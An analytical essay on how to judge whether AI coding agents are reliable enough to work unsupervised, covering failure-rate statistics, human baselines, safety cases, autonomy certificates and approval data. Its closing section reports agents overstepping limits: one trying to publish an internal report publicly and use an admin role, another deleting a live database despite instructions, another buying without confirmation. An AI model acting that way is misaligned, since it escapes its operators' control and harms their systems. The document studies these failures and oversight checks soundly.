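Licensing also helped, because the state decides who is a lawyer and so it was obvious whom DoNotPay should have asked to check its documents. The State Bar of California had already investigated the company for practising law without a licence, and sent it a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023. Programmers had no comparable body that could have objected to Devin's title.

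Some of a lawyer's work is also easier to check than software. A reviewer can look up the deadline for a claim, the most a small claims court can award, and whether the court has jurisdiction. Whether a program is correct often depends on what one customer wanted, which may not be written down.

Law has a clear entry requirement and qualified judges, but the FTC had no error rate for human lawyers, and the same baseline is missing in software. Suppose DoNotPay had asked lawyers to judge 100 of its letters without knowing who wrote them, and they had approved 80. To decide whether the service performed like a lawyer, the FTC would have needed to know how many of 100 letters by human lawyers the same judges would approve.

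### Let the buyer test it

Sellers of coding agents can reasonably reply that their customers are mostly businesses with their own engineers, who understand "AI software engineer" as describing the kind of work the product does. The title guarantees little even when a person holds it. Anyone who doubts the claim can run a trial, as Liquid AI did for $212, and cancel if the agent disappoints. On this view, Cognition's revenue is evidence that many customers ran trials and liked the results.

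This is persuasive for a company like Citigroup, and a trial on the buyer's own code is better evidence than any benchmark. It is less persuasive for a small business without programmers, which can't judge the code it receives. Small trials also miss rare faults. If one change in 200 causes a serious failure, a trial of 20 changes has a 90% chance of finding none. A successful trial also may not predict how well the agent works across a large company. Cognition formed an alliance with the consultancy McKinsey in November 2026 to sell Devin to such companies, and *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies* (Dina, 2026) quotes McKinsey as calling it "a completely different thing" to scale the agent across 2,000 developers.

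When sellers leave the testing to buyers, thousands of buyers also repeat work that the seller could do once and publish. Cognition claims in its performance review of Devin that the agent is good at clearly specified tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. To test this, the company could give 100 such tasks to Devin and to a group of junior engineers, have reviewers judge the results without knowing who produced them, and publish the failures and the human time spent on both sides.

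## What would show that an agent is safe to leave unsupervised

A trial of 100 tasks might show that an agent's work is about as good as a junior engineer's, but it would show much less about whether anyone needs to check that work. If the agent caused no serious failures in the trial, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a company that gave it 100 tasks a day would average three serious failures a day.

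A seller who calls an agent "safe to leave unsupervised" may mean that it makes mistakes no more often than a person, that its mistakes cost no more, or that its risk is acceptable however well a person would do. Suppose a clerk gets 5% of refunds wrong and each mistake costs $100, for an average of $5 per refund. An agent gets 3% wrong at the same cost per mistake, but once in 10,000 refunds it also corrupts the accounts, which costs $1 million. The agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerk, but they cost an average of $103 per refund.

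Claims about frequency and cost need a human baseline, but a decision about acceptable risk does not. A shop might decide that it can tolerate only one wrong refund in 1,000, in which case neither the clerk nor the agent should work unchecked. It might also let an agent sort product photos with a 10% error rate even if people manage 2%, because a misfiled photo does little harm.

### How many clean tasks are enough

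If an agent fails a share p of its tasks, and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 tasks, and two raise it to about 6,300.

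A good agent can easily fall short of this standard. An agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks has half the permitted failure rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it could fail no more than about once in 58,000 tasks.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, gives a well-known calculation of this kind for cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

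Showing that the cars are better than people takes far longer. If they had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, a study would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the same fleet would take 518 years to drive that far. If they had 5% fewer, the study would need 215 billion miles. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so detecting a 20% reduction in reported crashes would take only 65 million miles.

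Waymo has driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver, according to the trade group NetChoice's *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn’t Human*. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall short of the 275 million miles. The software safety specialist Thomas (2016) added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that such mileages are enough only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, equally often. Similarly, three thousand tasks completed without a failure on well-documented projects show little about how an agent would do on a neglected one.

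Agents are easier to test than cars in one respect, because a company can run thousands of copies at once on a duplicate of its system without endangering anyone. But someone has to check the results, and at 15 minutes per task, checking 3,000 tasks takes 750 hours. If the checkers notice only half of all failures, finding none in those 3,000 tasks shows only that the true failure rate is below about 2 in 1,000.

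### Showing that an agent is no worse than a person

A seller that claims its agent makes mistakes no more often than a person can use a non-inferiority test, as Doria and colleagues did for reverse engineering. When the agent and the people work on separate sets of tasks, a standard approximation gives the number of tasks each group needs:

tasks per group = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [a(1 − a) + h(1 − h)] / m²

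Here a is the agent's expected error rate, h is the expected human error rate, and m is the margin, the largest difference the tester would accept. This version assumes that a and h are equal. The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of passing an agent whose error rate exceeds the human rate by m, and the 0.842 gives an agent that is as good as people an 80% chance of passing.

| Error rate of both groups | Margin | Tasks per group |
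|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 percentage points | 1,500 |
| 5% | 1 percentage point | 5,900 |
| 5% | 0.5 percentage points | 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 percentage points | 12,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 percentage points | 309,000 |

If people make mistakes on 5% of tasks and the test allows a margin of one percentage point, an agent could make a fifth more mistakes than people and still count as "no worse". At an error rate of 0.1%, the same one-fifth increase is a margin of only 0.02 percentage points, and the test then needs 309,000 tasks per group.

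The human half of the test would take the most work. If each task takes a person two hours, 5,900 tasks take 11,800 hours, more than four times the human work in METR's original time-horizon study. A better agent would need fewer tasks, about 1,300 per group if its true error rate were 4% and people's were 5%.

Kalra and Paddock mention non-inferiority tests as a way to reduce the mileage, but they explain that their figures are optimistic because they treat the human death rate as a known constant. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Software has no established human rate, and programmers' tools are changing faster than cars did. A tester would have to measure people and agents at about the same time and repeat the human measurements periodically.

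### Where the formulas are too generous

Both calculations assume that the agent stays the same throughout the test. A company that gives an agent 500 tasks a month needs six months to reach 3,000, and the seller may replace the underlying model before then. The company could carry over the old results only by assuming that the new model is at least as reliable on every kind of task. A higher benchmark score only weakly supports that assumption, since a new model can solve more problems overall and still fail at some that the old one solved.

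The formulas also assume independent tasks. Suppose a test consists of 30 nearly identical requests from each of 100 customers, and the agent always gets all or none of a customer's requests right. The tester has run 3,000 tasks but only has 100 independent results, so a clean record shows only that the failure rate is below 3%, not that it is below 0.1%. Running 600 tasks five times each has a similar problem, because the agent may fail on a kind of task that isn't among the 600.

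Rare, severe losses are the hardest to rule out. The refund agent corrupts the accounts once in 10,000 refunds, so a trial of 3,000 refunds has a 74% chance of missing the problem entirely. The tester would then estimate that the agent's mistakes cost about $3 per refund, when they actually cost $103, and conclude that the agent was cheaper than the clerk.

### Thresholds that don't depend on people

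A regulator or company can avoid the human baseline by choosing an absolute limit, but it still needs evidence that the machine meets that limit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the US Federal Aviation Administration's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, with no reference to pilots' error rates. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, so aviation relies on controlling how developers write the software.

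Several substitutes for a human comparison combine a limit with some way of judging whether an agent meets it.

| Substitute | Who sets the threshold | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability measures | The organisation using the agent | How much inconsistency and harm it can tolerate |
| Safety case | The developer proposes it and a reviewer accepts or rejects it | An argument that harm will stay within stated limits |
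| Error budget | Whoever runs the service | How many failures customers will put up with |
| Autonomy certificate | Presumably the certifying body | The proposal doesn't specify any |
| Insurance | The insurer, through its prices and exclusions | Expected claims |
| Audit | Whoever writes the audit criteria | Which controls a careful company should have |

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve reliability measures, which cover whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with changed conditions, can predict when it will fail, and limits the harm when it does. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, running each task five times.

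Their measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over the tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task. Two agents could each succeed 80% of the time and score differently. An agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one with an 80% chance of completing each task scores 0.36 over many runs. The measure captures the unpredictability that worried Answer.AI's staff. But an agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside a success rate.

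All 15 models had low or modest outcome consistency, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years while accuracy rose a great deal. Many models handled simulated technical faults well but gave different results when someone reworded the instructions. Newer models' stated confidence was closer on average to their actual success rate, but on the general assistant tasks they were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent with that weakness can't be relied on to ask for help at the right moment.

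Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They suggest that each organisation set its own minimum scores that an agent must reach before leaving a trial. Their tests are also too small to establish a low rate of severe harm. An agent with no serious violation on any of the 26 customer service tasks could still commit one on 11% of similar tasks. High scores are therefore not enough to clear an agent, as the researchers themselves warn, though low scores are a good reason to reject one.

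A safety case depends less on counting successful tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) describes it as an evidence-based argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, with stated objectives and a stated scope. To show by testing that an agent deletes a customer database less than once in a million tasks, a company would need 3 million tasks without a deletion. If the agent has no permission to delete the database, a reviewer can check that restriction instead. Such restrictions are the most practical way to deal with severe losses that somebody has foreseen. They don't address unforeseen losses, and the argument fails if a user later grants the permission.

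An error budget is the amount of failure a service's managers agree to tolerate over a period. Suppose a shop handles 10,000 refunds a month and accepts 20 wrong ones. It lets an agent work alone until the agent makes 20 mistakes, then goes back to approving each refund. An agent with an error rate of 0.3% would typically use up the budget in about 20 days. The shop needs no proof in advance, but it gathers its evidence from mistakes that affect real customers. This approach is reasonable for refunds the shop can correct, but it is a bad idea when a single failure could ruin the company.

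Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At level 5, the observer can only watch the agent and switch it off. A third party, such as a government agency or a non-profit, would test the agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the model, the tools or the environment changed. Renewal addresses the problem of changing models, but frequent updates could make it expensive.

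The certificate would show that an agent acts at a certain level of autonomy "and no higher", but not that it is safe at that level. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, and the ratings of existing products support this view. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates Claude Code from level 1 to level 4, depending on its settings. Most evaluations of autonomy nevertheless rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

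The test that Feng and colleagues sketch has some of the same weakness. The tester first runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement until the agent reaches a success rate T. Suppose an agent completes 85% of tasks alone and 96% when a user approves its main steps. It is at level 5 if T is 80%, but at level 4 if T is 95%. The level therefore depends on T, and the proposal doesn't give a value for T or a method of choosing one.

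Insurers could set a threshold without defining competence. They would charge more for riskier agents, and a company that found the premium too high would keep a person in charge. But insurers need a record of claims to price the risk, and a new agent doesn't have one. Kalra and Paddock faced the same problem with self-driving cars and suggested pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability while the evidence accumulates. Auditors could start sooner because they don't need past claims to check that a company restricts its agents' permissions. But like a SOC 2 report, a clean audit would describe the company's controls, not how often its agents fail.

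### Approval habits

Users already leave agents unsupervised without any of this evidence. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed its settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had switched from approving every step to intervening when something went wrong, which is a reasonable way to supervise an agent only while somebody is watching it.

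Growing trust is some evidence of competence, because users see the results and could go back to approving each step. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But people who had bad experiences probably stopped using the product long before their 750th session. Trust can also grow while the agent stays the same. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew steadily, without jumping when new models came out, and it lists growing trust among the likely reasons.

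Approvals are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. In a coding study with 1,053 hired professional testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Since users approve 97% of ordinary requests and testers approved about 86% of dangerous ones, an approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe.

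Some designers would use approvals to decide how much freedom an agent gets. In a test of *Hedwig* (2026), a prototype coding agent, the agent asked for fewer approvals after a simulated user approved 95% of its requests. It could then skip the approval step for low-risk plans, but not for changes to security-sensitive files. Claude Code's users approve requests even more often, so a rule like this could give an agent more freedom because its user isn't paying attention.

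Users' reactions to the finished work are more informative. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that people corrected or objected to Claude Code's work after about 46% of their prompts. Some of them had probably just changed their minds, but in unsupervised work the results they objected to would already have taken effect. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. In Anthropic's own data, however, the agent asked questions more often than users interrupted. Whichever is typical, an unsupervised agent has to detect its own uncertainty, because nobody is there to interrupt it.

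In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most approvals with auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Requiring both the check and the testers' approval would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, which is a strong argument against keeping the approvals as they were.

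This is a measured human baseline for one narrow task, noticing a dangerous command. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer protecting her own company's database. Anthropic says it wanted to know whether auto mode is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". This is like comparing a robotaxi with the average driver instead of a careful and competent one.

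The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the post doesn't give the share of all sessions that the system flagged. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 4% of auto mode sessions, such actions would have occurred in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 10 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions.

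Even if the check is better than the average user, it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous and how much damage it could do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Acting without authority

An agent can also do good work that nobody authorised. Anthropic describes two cases among its own staff. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both attempts. Other companies' agents have completed unauthorised actions. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite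 instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

Better programming wouldn't have prevented any of these, because a correctly written command can still delete a database that the agent had no authority to delete. A test that grades only the finished work could miss them, so testers need to examine the record of everything the agent did. People exceed their authority at work too, but none of the human baselines for software measures how often, so a company whose agent does so once in 10,000 tasks can't tell whether its engineers do so more or less often. The company can still decide which actions it wouldn't tolerate from anyone and withhold the permissions they require.
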